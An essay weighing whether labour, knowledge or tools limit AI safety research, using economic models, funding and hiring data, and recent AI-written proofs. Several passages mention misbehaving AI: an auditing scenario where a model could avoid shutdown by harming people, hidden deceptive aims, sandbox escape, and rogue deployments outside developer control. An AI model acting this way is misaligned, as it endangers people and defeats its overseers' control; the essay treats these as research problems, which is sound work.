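# What limits progress in AI safety research: knowledge, tools or researcher labour

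## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. The field can run short of skilled people, effective methods or equipment, and the shortage that matters most differs from problem to problem.

Engineers have known for years how to prove mathematically that ordinary software meets its written requirements, but few programs have such a proof. One exception is seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose proof took about 20 person-years according to Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction*. *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* says such proofs are rare because there is an enormous amount of existing code and very few developers know how to use the proof tools.

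Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a different difficulty, because nobody has a method that reliably shows what such a model is aiming at. Leike, who leads alignment research at Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes the best overall measure in use there in *Alignment is not solved*. An AI "auditor" places the model in a scenario, such as one where it can avoid an imminent shutdown only by harming people, and tries to draw it into misbehaving. A separate AI judge then scores the transcript. Leike calls the measure "very imperfect". It records what the model did in the scenarios researchers thought to try, and they still have to infer its aims. A thousand extra engineers with the right training could have verified much more software over the past decade, but it is much less clear what they would have done about the aims of a language model.

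### What the field covers

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which the article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, in the AI publication Transformer, defines as getting an AI system to do what its user wants. Alignment in this sense is about a system's motives, so an aligned system may still be too weak to succeed at its task. It may also faithfully serve a fraudster, and the harm an aligned system can do is one reason the field also studies misuse. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works on both problems. Its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists attackers who use AI to cause large-scale harm and developers who lose control of highly intelligent systems. Safety researchers train models to behave better, test them for dangerous abilities, monitor them at work, and design restrictions that should hold even if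 a model is untrustworthy. Work that aims to make AI systems more able is called capabilities research.

Secure software is software that an attacker cannot turn against its owners. AI safety depends on it in several places, including the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. AXRP's episode 30 (2024), an interview with the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, covers how to keep the weights of powerful AIs from being leaked or stolen. A thief could also retrain the stolen model. Leike writes that it "would be pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable as the real one.

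AI agents also operate inside other software. An agent that runs commands on a computer usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, and a flaw in the sandbox can let it out. Outside the laboratories, power grids, hospitals and banks also depend on software. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier foresees AIs that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) in systems worldwide. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and fix them permanently.

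The strongest known protection against such flaws is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The specification states precisely what the program must and must not do. For a file server, it might require that no user can ever read another user's files without permission. Ordinary testing checks that rule in some cases, while a proof covers all of them, including cases no tester thought of. A small, trusted program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof, but it cannot determine whether the specification is the right one. If the rule about files doesn't cover backups, a program proved correct may still leave the backups open to everyone.

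Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Language models are neural networks, so nobody wrote their rules by hand. Instead, training adjusted billions of numbers until the outputs were good. An engineer with access to the model can read all of these numbers and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find which parts of the network respond to which concepts, and how one step of the computation leads to the next. They hope above all to see deception or a hidden aim directly, whereas an audit can only observe behaviour. Current uses are more modest. Leike reports that Anthropic used "white-box" methods, which examine a model's internals, to estimate how much a model's awareness that it was being tested affected its behaviour.

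### Labour, knowledge and tools

A field's binding constraint is the input or step whose increase would speed up progress most at the present margin, meaning given what the field already has. For example, a laboratory with two hundred researchers and almost no computing power would gain little from one more researcher, however important researchers are in general.

Labour limits progress when the methods are known but there aren't enough skilled hours to apply them. In an orchard at harvest, for example, everybody may know how to pick apples and have the ladders and crates they need, but fruit still rots on the trees because there are too few pickers. Formal verification was long in much the same position, though the people doing it needed years of training.

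A knowledge constraint exists when no known method would solve the problem, however many people applied it. For example, the common cold has no known cure, so doubling the number of doctors who treat it would not cure more patients. The alignment team at UK AISI puts the control of very advanced AI in this category, warning in its agenda that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

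A tool constraint exists when a field has the people and methods it needs but lacks computing power, model access, software or measuring instruments. For example, a university group may have a well-designed experiment on the internals of a leading model but be unable to run it because the company doesn't share the weights.

Labour and knowledge are harder to separate than the example of the orchard and the cold suggests, because people find new methods by working. The distinction is between hours spent applying a method and hours spent looking for one. Extra hours of searching help, but less reliably, and often not in proportion to the time added. Ajeya Cotra, who has led grantmaking for technical AI safety, gave 80,000 Hours the example of a deep theoretical problem whose solution takes several insights, each building on the one before. If a hundred AIs work on it in parallel, one of them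 finds the first insight. All hundred then start looking for the next, and three or four steps may still remain.

A real need can also fall into more than one category. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment needs more than a single clever idea, and calls for ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to a user's intent. This requires both hardware and methods for using it well, and researchers so far have only some of those methods.

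### Agents and the tasks they can do

Until recently, only people did the labour in this field, but AI agents now do some of it. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that writes or changes software from a user's description. It edits the files, runs the tests and fixes errors over many steps with little supervision. A research agent also proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results. Anthropic uses the name automated alignment researchers (AARs) for its Claude-based research agents that work on alignment problems, such as reducing a model's tendency to deceive.

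Effective labour measures the work of people and AI agents on one scale. It is the number of human research hours plus the number of human hours that AI work replaces at equal quality. Suppose an agent finishes overnight a job that would have taken a competent engineer forty hours, and the engineer then spends ten hours repairing the result. The agent has added thirty hours of effective labour. If the repair takes fifty hours, the agent has reduced effective labour by ten hours.

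How much an agent can contribute depends heavily on the task. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), optimists and sceptics alike separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A related distinction turns on whether anyone can tell a good result from a bad one. Leike, in the newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, wrote about "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks in November 2024, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the terms these definitions:

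- A crisp task is one whose success can be verified and on which experts reliably agree. Proving a theorem is crisp, and so is writing the code for an experiment.
- A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy.

A fuzzy task can be easy. Hardly anyone could write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can tell whether an answer is right. The difficult tasks are those that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement of the answer is systematically flawed.

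Crisp tasks suit agents because failures are easy to detect and waste little effort. When a proof checker rejects a faulty proof, the agent can try again as often as necessary, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. Many tasks in capabilities research are roughly of this kind, such as repeatedly training a model, scoring it on a standard test and adjusting it. Alignment researchers would like an equally plain signal of whether a model in real use ever takes a seriously harmful action, but they cannot responsibly release a dangerous model to find out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes tasks with this problem as "unsafe to verify". Researchers therefore work with proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and have to make a fuzzy judgement about how much a good score on the proxy means.

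The two labels mark the ends of a spectrum. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether a metric improved, and normal science by whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is correct. For conceptual research, they have little to go on except thinking about it. Carlsmith classes a good deal of alignment research as normal science, which is encouraging because people have a fairly good record of judging that kind of work.

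A single project can also contain both kinds of task. Interpretability researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate "features". In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) classes training one on a chosen layer with given settings as specified technical execution, work that AI is quickly taking over. Africa puts working out what a feature represents in a more open-ended category. The AARs have so far worked on fairly crisp tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure.

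### What depends on the answer

Anyone funding AI safety research has to guess what is limiting its progress. The money can hire experienced researchers, train new ones, buy computing power, pay for AI agents or back an unproven idea, and each of these is a poor purchase if the main limit is something else. New engineers cannot apply a method that nobody has. Processors sit idle if the team has no experiment worth running, and a brilliant idea remains untested if nobody is available to work on it.

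Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The foundation encourages the groups it supports to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries, so it is funding both tools and labour. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Of that, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

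That balance may shift. Cotra, then an adviser at the same foundation, told 80,000 Hours that over 80% of its grant money paid human salaries, and that within a few years most of it should perhaps go to AI services and rented processors. Some managers already see staff and AI tools as substitutes. In an informal poll that Leike describes, taken around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Africa advises funders to stop paying for the capacity to implement experiments and to spend instead on senior researchers with good judgement about what to work on. Another option is to fund a range of outside ideas. OpenAI has put money into a UK AISI funding round in which projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, with optional computing power and expert support.

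People in the field disagree about what it needs most. Some say it needs more labour, human or artificial. Brundage, in *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*, complains that only a tiny fraction of the industry's talent and time goes into making AI safe and secure. Others say it needs new ideas. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes newcomers who produce tangible results without working on the problems that hold the field back. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about checking, because research that looks convincing may contain errors that no reviewer catches. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* places the main obstacle to automated alignment research in institutions, which would have to build the capacity to use it well.

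## How to tell which constraint binds

Each of these opinions implies a prediction about what would happen if the field had more of one input. To compare them, we can estimate the percentage by which progress would rise if one input grew by 1% and the others stayed fixed. Economists call this the elasticity of output with respect to that input, and the binding constraint is the input with the highest elasticity. If 1% more researcher hours would give a laboratory 0.6% more useful results a year, and 1% more computing power would give it 0.3% more, then labour is the binding constraint, although extra computing power would help too. The comparison uses percentages because researcher hours and processors are measured in different units.

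### Scarcity, cost and complaints

Development economists use the same idea to advise poor countries. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised governments that cannot carry out every desirable reform to start with the constraints whose easing would help most, though they compared absolute gains in welfare, not percentages. They warned that the biggest distortion in an economy may matter very little. For example, abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing might bring almost no gain if a country's firms have few projects worth borrowing for. Similarly, a scarce skill is not necessarily a constraint. Experts in medieval Latin are much rarer than programmers, but AI laboratories do not need more of them.

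The most expensive input is not necessarily the binding one. Cotra's estimate that salaries took over 80% of her foundation's grant money does not show whether more staff would have sped up the research. But cost does matter when a funder decides what to buy. If the laboratory in the example spends £10 million a year on staff and £1 million on computing, then £100,000 buys 1% more staff or 10% more computing. The extra staff would raise output by 0.6% and the extra computing by roughly 3%, so computing is the better purchase even though labour is the binding constraint.

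Complaints are harder to interpret. Hahn, in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, quotes Hausmann's example of the Sahara, where camels thrive and hippopotamuses are scarce. Hippopotamuses need far more water, which suggests that lack of water keeps animals out. Rodrik used the example to question surveys of successful firms about their main problems, since those firms, like camels, are the ones that can cope with the shortage. Hahn replies that even a camel would worry about water. He adds that what holds back existing firms may differ from what stops new ones from starting, and a survey of existing firms covers only the first. Surveys of working AI safety researchers likewise miss what keeps others from entering the field. If nearly all the thriving university groups studied questions that need little computing power, that would be better evidence of a shortage of computing power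 than those groups' complaints.

### When labour becomes ten times as plentiful

AI agents could raise the labour available for some research by far more than one per cent. How much a large increase achieves depends on how well labour can replace the other inputs. Economists often describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

R = A[aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the rate of progress, L is effective labour and K is tools. A measures how productive the field's methods make labour and tools, and the weight on labour is a, a number between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is high when labour can easily replace missing tools. For example, a team short of computing power might spend extra hours redesigning an experiment to run on a small model. For that work, σ is high if the experiment gives the same result on the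 small model as on a large one, and low if the behaviour being studied appears only in the largest models.

With A = 1 and a = 0.5, one unit each of labour and tools gives R = 1. Suppose labour then rises to 10 while tools stay at 1.

- With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and R = 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8.
- With σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula breaks down, but as ρ approaches zero R approaches L^a × K^(1−a). Here that is the square root of 10, about 3.2.
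- With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and R = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², or about 4.3.

The elasticity of labour is its share of the sum in the square brackets, and the elasticity of tools is the remaining share. The table shows both elasticities after the tenfold rise and what a hundredfold rise would achieve.

| σ | R when L = 10 | R when L = 100 | Gain from 1% more labour, at L = 10 | Gain from 1% more tools, at L = 10 |
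|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.09% | 0.91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 0.76% | 0.24% |

The top row is the limit as σ falls to zero, where R becomes A times the smaller of L and K. A haulage firm with one lorry is close to this case, because a second driver on the same shift adds no deliveries. If the firm has exactly one driver per lorry, it can deliver more only by adding both. A project made of consecutive steps behaves similarly, since speeding up one step leaves the time for the others unchanged.

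In this example, labour and tools both start at 1, and labour then grows tenfold. Before the increase, 1% more labour was worth as much as 1% more tools. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, 1% more tools is now worth ten times as much as 1% more labour, so tools have become the binding constraint. Output can never pass 2 while tools stay at 1, however much labour the field adds. If σ is 2, labour binds more tightly than before, even though there is ten times as much of it. Adding labour therefore shifts the limit to another input only if σ is below 1, and whether that is true of researchers and computing power has to be measured.

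People who discuss AI-assisted safety research often assume a production function without writing it down. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two simple versions. In the additive one, humans do some of the work and AIs do the rest, so human research today hardly matters if AIs will do far more later. In the multiplicative one, better human understanding makes all the AI work more valuable, and humans' ability to direct and judge that work increasingly becomes the bottleneck. This is a good argument for building up human understanding now, but multiplying the two inputs doesn't by itself create a bottleneck. If progress equals human understanding times AI labour, 1% more of either raises it by 1%, and extra AI labour never loses its value. Human judgement can become the limit only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is below 1.

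### How labour produces knowledge

In the production function, A stands for what the field knows how to do. Under a knowledge constraint, A is zero, and so is R, however many people and machines there are. When A is above zero, comparing its elasticity with those of labour and tools is misleading, because a field cannot buy A directly and can only spend hours looking for better methods. Such a comparison would never rank knowledge below labour or tools, since a 1% increase in A always raises R by 1%, while the elasticities of the other two add up to 1.

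For those hours, economists who study growth use an equation for the stock of knowledge in a whole field or economy:

dA/dt = δL^λA^φ

The left side is the rate at which knowledge grows, L is now the labour spent on research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make discoveries ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, the rate rises only about 3.2 times, because several teams work on the same idea and only the first to find it adds anything. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the rate of discovery. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λA^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement every year, even if past discoveries make new ones easier.

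The evidence for ideas becoming harder to find in this sense is strong. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The 2017 working-paper version divides the main chip firms' total research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. Density grew by a steady 35% a year throughout, so output per researcher fell by the same factor of 18. The paper also finds that research productivity fell for crop yields and medicine, and that it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s for the American economy as a whole.

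Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 in their main figures, but they say there is no consensus on its value. They also checked their results with λ at 3/4, where ten times the labour gives about 5.6 times the rate of discovery. With λ at 0.5, the 18-fold rise in researchers would count as only about a 4.2-fold rise (the square root of 18), and the productivity of chip research would still have fallen by the same factor. They expect more duplication when research effort doubles within a year than when it grows slowly, and a laboratory that starts thousands of agents in an afternoon is an extreme case of sudden growth.

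### Three thought experiments

Nobody has measured these exponents for AI safety, but we can get a rough idea of what limits a field by imagining that it had more knowledge, better tools or more researchers.

- **Ten times the staff.** The newcomers are as skilled as the present researchers and know the same methods.
- **A complete handbook from a future field.** It explains every method that researchers will ever discover, but contains no finished work, so somebody still has to apply the methods.
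- **Perfect instruments.** Researchers get unlimited computing power, full access to every model and exact measurements of anything they can already define.

The restrictions matter because a handbook that included the finished proof for a particular program would supply labour as well as knowledge. A perfect lie detector for language models would not count as an instrument, because nobody can yet define what it should measure.

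Labour is the main constraint in the first example, a proof that the kernel, or core, of an operating system meets its specification. Ten times the staff could prove several kernels at once, or finish one sooner, though not ten times sooner, because some parts of a proof depend on others. The handbook would probably contain techniques that save time, but the engineers can manage without it because the methods used to prove the seL4 kernel are public. Perfect instruments would shorten the wait for the proof checker, but people would still have to write the proof. A program that writes proofs by itself would count as added labour, even if it were sold as a tool.

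Detecting deception inside a language model is limited mainly by knowledge. Ten times the staff could run many more audits and experiments, and would surely learn something, but they would have no established method to apply. Perfect instruments would help groups that cannot get at a model's weights. Researchers inside AI companies already have that access, but they don't know which combinations of numbers would amount to an intention to deceive. A handbook containing the missing knowledge would give them the answer and a way to check it. Applying its method might then take years, in which case labour would become the next constraint.

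The effect of a tenfold increase in one input can hide the effect of a small one. In the example with σ at 0.5, ten times the staff less than doubled output, which makes labour look unimportant. Yet at the start, 1% more labour raised output exactly as much as 1% more tools. It helps to ask how much the first few newcomers would add, and at what point the rest would have nothing useful to do.

### Can enough attempts replace a missing idea?

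One objection to the verdict on deception is that a shortage of knowledge may simply be a shortage of labour. In the growth equation, new knowledge depends on labour (L), and the argument is that if researchers make enough attempts, one of them will find the idea.

This argument came up in December 2026 over P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A program can check that 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another by looking up 44,850 pairs, but no known method of finding such a group is much faster than trying every possible group, and there are far too many to try. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicts that neither people nor machines will settle the question in his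 lifetime. He writes that there are no good approaches and that setting language models on it is like "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon". A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months or days, and that other problems once looked just as hopeless.

Part of this disagreement is about λ. Suppose agents supply a hundred times the present labour. Leaving φ aside, they make a century's worth of discoveries in one year if λ is 1, and in ten years if λ is 0.5. A chain of insights like the one Cotra described would take longer still.

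Patrick could point to the AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic released on 23 November 2026. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant's conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with w and x in the top row and y and z below, the determinant is wz − xy and the permanent is wz + xy. Larger grids have more terms, but the permanent still has only plus signs. The determinant of an n-by-n grid takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of n, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n. Valiant conjectured that no method could reduce the number of operations for the permanent to a fixed power of n.

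Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains Anthropic's result that computing the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n. Earlier that year, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson was excited by an AI-written proof that the permanent needs about n² log log n steps, hardly more than the n² numbers in the grid.

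Researchers had developed a programme based on algebraic geometry to separate the permanent from the determinant. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, neither proof uses it. Both end with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from each item on a list in at least one place. Aaronson calls this "the oldest trick in the book". A new argument built partly from old techniques solved a problem that had seemed to need a powerful new theory.

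AI has also found new approaches where searching had stopped making progress. One old puzzle is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are not enough. In OpenAI's later proof that five are not enough, the AI showed that any five-colouring would imply another of a mathematically better-behaved kind, and then ruled out that kind. Mathematicians had studied similar colourings before, but had not used them to prove anything about all colourings. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, at first assumed that the proof came from a cleverer search for a larger network.

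Labour can relieve a knowledge constraint, but experts are poor at predicting when it will. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and did not imagine that within five years it would be finding proofs itself.

Failed attempts also help show which constraint binds. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the AI behind OpenAI's October release of 372 solved problems had solved under 10% of those it was given. More attempts of the same quality may not solve the rest. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes giving GPT-5.5 a problem that his 2016 theorem had left open. It made little progress, but about a month later he received OpenAI's AI-written solution. This was not a controlled comparison, since OpenAI may have used far more computing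 power than Yuen.

A theorem also shows that some attempts to settle P versus NP will fail. It concerns programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary helper that instantly answers questions of one fixed kind. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. Diagonalization and step-by-step simulation of programs work the same way whichever oracle is present, so they cannot settle the question by themselves. Computational Complexity (2026) made this point in June, five months before diagonalization helped to prove VP ≠ VNP. A million agents restricted to those techniques would all fail, so labour helps only if some of it goes into finding a different kind of argument. The case for calling deception a knowledge problem is weaker, because it rests on researchers' experience rather than a theorem.

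### Searching without a proof checker

The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for the proof checker Lean. Lean did not supply the idea, and Fortnow advises against using it to attack P versus NP while nobody has a viable approach. But it makes a search with many failures practical, because it can identify a successful attempt before anyone understands it. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of containing the right idea, 5,000 independent attempts have a better than 99% chance of finding it at least once. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood OpenAI's Lean-certified proof of the unique games conjecture, another well-known problem, when it was published.

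Even in mathematics, people have to state the right theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that a mistake in translating a theorem into Lean could lead it to verify something other than what the mathematician intended. Valiant's conjecture had an exact statement decades before anyone proved it, but researchers have no agreed statement of "this model is not deceiving its users" to translate.

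When researchers have to judge the attempts themselves, most of the methods they accept can be faulty. Suppose agents propose 5,000 methods for detecting deception, of which five work. Reviewers recognise a working method 90% of the time and wrongly accept a faulty one 5% of the time. They will accept four or five working methods and about 250 faulty ones, so fewer than 2% of the accepted methods will work. With ten times as many proposals of the same quality, they would accept about 45 working methods and 2,500 faulty ones, and the percentage would stay the same.

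A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* had the same difficulty on a small scale. Language models helped only with questions whose answers the commenter almost knew, because the models typically gave several convincing wrong answers before a correct one. Better judgement would help far more than extra attempts. If the reviewers in the example accepted only one in 2,000 faulty methods, they would accept two or three faulty methods in total, and nearly two-thirds of the methods they accepted would work.

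## Whether skilled people are in short supply

McAleese (2025) estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research in September 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure covers 67 active organisations. McAleese checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of researchers. UK AISI had the most, with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, with 31. Google DeepMind had 30 and OpenAI 15.

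McAleese's technical count is probably too low, because it covers teams that work on safety full-time and leaves out people elsewhere in a company who do so occasionally. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 members. Another noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were well above those published in 2022, and suggested that the latest count might be similarly low, which would put the true number between 900 and 1,200. The non-technical count may be too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, guessed that only a quarter of the centre's 25 people worked on the relevant risks.

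McAleese also estimates that the technical field grows by 21% a year. This is probably too low, because the calculation uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding. The 2010 total therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes the early field look larger than it was.

### What employers advertise for

Six hundred people may be enough for some kinds of work but far too few for others. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security vacancies from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Each vacancy has one or more skill labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

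| Skill | All vacancies | AI companies | Leadership posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | not given | 52% |

These percentages measure demand, but a shortage also depends on supply. A job filled in a week counts the same as one that stays open for a year. The board also misses many senior jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that employers often say they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but may not advertise those roles publicly.

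### Researchers and their supervisors

MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research, has asked employers twice what they lack. In early 2024 its staff interviewed 31 researchers, funders and heads of organisations. Kidd, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, reports the results, which divide researchers into three types:

- **Connectors** set new research agendas.
- **Iterators** run experiments and develop an agenda that already exists.
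- **Amplifiers** make other researchers more productive, for example by managing them or coordinating their projects.

At that time, the safety teams of the big AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff most wanted iterators, while organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted amplifiers, according to MATS's table of needs. A summary of *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* explains that the companies wanted experienced iterators to clear a backlog of experiments, which is a clear labour constraint.

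John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS in late 2025, with 23 interviews. Employers still wanted iterators, but their main difficulty was a lack of senior researchers to supervise juniors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision and turn away promising candidates who need more.

Suppose an organisation has ten senior researchers and each can supervise three juniors. It has room for 30 juniors, however many apply. Hiring one more senior researcher would add four people to the staff, counting the three extra juniors. The organisation is short of labour, but only of senior researchers.

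AI explains much of the change since 2024. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expect connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. They also expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Senior engineers already get more out of coding agents because they notice badly designed code, which juniors often accept and somebody later has to rewrite. In a reply to a reader, Teichman added that AI companies now want iterators with exceptional "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones. Both rounds of interviews were small and anonymous, so the change in emphasis is more reliable than any exact ranking.

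The number of people in training also suggests that juniors are not scarce. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that bring people into the field, expected about 20 research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. At McAleese's growth rates, the technical and non-technical fields together would gain fewer than 300 jobs in a year. If the field were twice as large and growing twice as fast, it would gain about 1,100, roughly half the number of fellows. The comparison is rough because some people attend several fellowships and others go on to work elsewhere. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) also found few openings for beginners. Of the 69 jobs advertised at eight organisations in June 2026, 6% were open to people early in their careers and 46% had an explicitly senior title.

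Pay also suggests a shortage of experienced people. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but couldn't find the people. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reported on the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, and gave METR's staff as 35 and its top advertised salary as $503,000. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. Its 2026 advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates. The bottom of the range rose by 58% and the top by 23%.

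Salaries normally rise when employers compete for too few people, but a shortage at METR does not necessarily mean a shortage across the field. If METR hires a safety researcher from Anthropic, METR's shortage eases and Anthropic's gets worse. Higher pay adds to the field's labour only when it attracts people from outside or persuades people already in it to stay. Competition may intensify, since Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that the proposed independent auditors of AI companies would also struggle to find staff.

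### Security specialists

Security work is a small part of the field and relies on experience that research fellowships rarely provide. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving reviewed it in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* (2026), and describes the review as relatively shallow and not the foundation's official position. Chaver picks out five neglected problems:

- keeping model weights and algorithms from theft and tampering
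- controlling who may use an AI system's dangerous abilities
- verifying securely how people use AI computing hardware
- getting useful work from AI systems that may be untrustworthy
- preventing, detecting and stopping "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs outside its developer's control.

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to these problems with the most extreme risks in mind, and that their combined effort equals 40 to 60 full-time jobs. Securing AI-written code, which is not on the list, has 120 to 150 contributors. The scarcest skills are those of mid-career security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers or national security agencies. The field also lacks engineers who know AI hardware and infrastructure in depth, people who can write and argue for technical standards, and leaders to start new projects.

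More workers would not necessarily solve a neglected problem. Chaver argues that security problems are well defined and that many techniques already exist, which is consistent with a labour constraint. But somebody still has to break the five problems down and find out which parts are feasible. Outside the AI companies, organisations that could turn a policy proposal into working technology often do not exist. A good engineer who wants to do this work might therefore find no employer, in which case the field first needs someone to found an organisation.

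AI safety organisations also have to compete with the rest of the economy for these engineers, and those who understand both AI and cybersecurity have plenty of other offers. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) covers a study of the G7 countries, where demand for cybersecurity staff in the six months to March was 9.5% higher than a year earlier. The share of vacancies in which employers asked for AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5%.

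### The case for generalists

When Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency in spring 2026, they argued that the field was now limited mainly by a shortage of generalists, meaning people who run programmes, recruit staff, make grants, manage operations or found organisations. The residency is a three-month programme to train 15 to 30 of them. By their count, programmes for everyone who isn't a researcher would train only about 300 people that year. They say that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants of whom no more than five meet the main requirements. Finance and legal posts are easier to fill, because an experienced accountant needs to know much less about AI safety than a programme manager who decides which researchers to train.

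They also believe that the field has more good ideas ready to carry out than people to organise the work, and that each additional researcher now contributes less, especially outside the most talented tenth. But they decline to say that generalists have more impact than researchers. This is consistent with their argument if they mean each group's total impact, because which group limits progress depends on how much one more person would add.

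Other employers' answers support part of this. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) lists chiefs of staff among the hardest people to hire, along with people who have policy experience, speak Mandarin, or combine European citizenship with knowledge of AI. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called recruiting amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" of building the field. Zurek's figures fit too, since more than half of leadership vacancies ask for management skills and fewer than a tenth ask for research skills.

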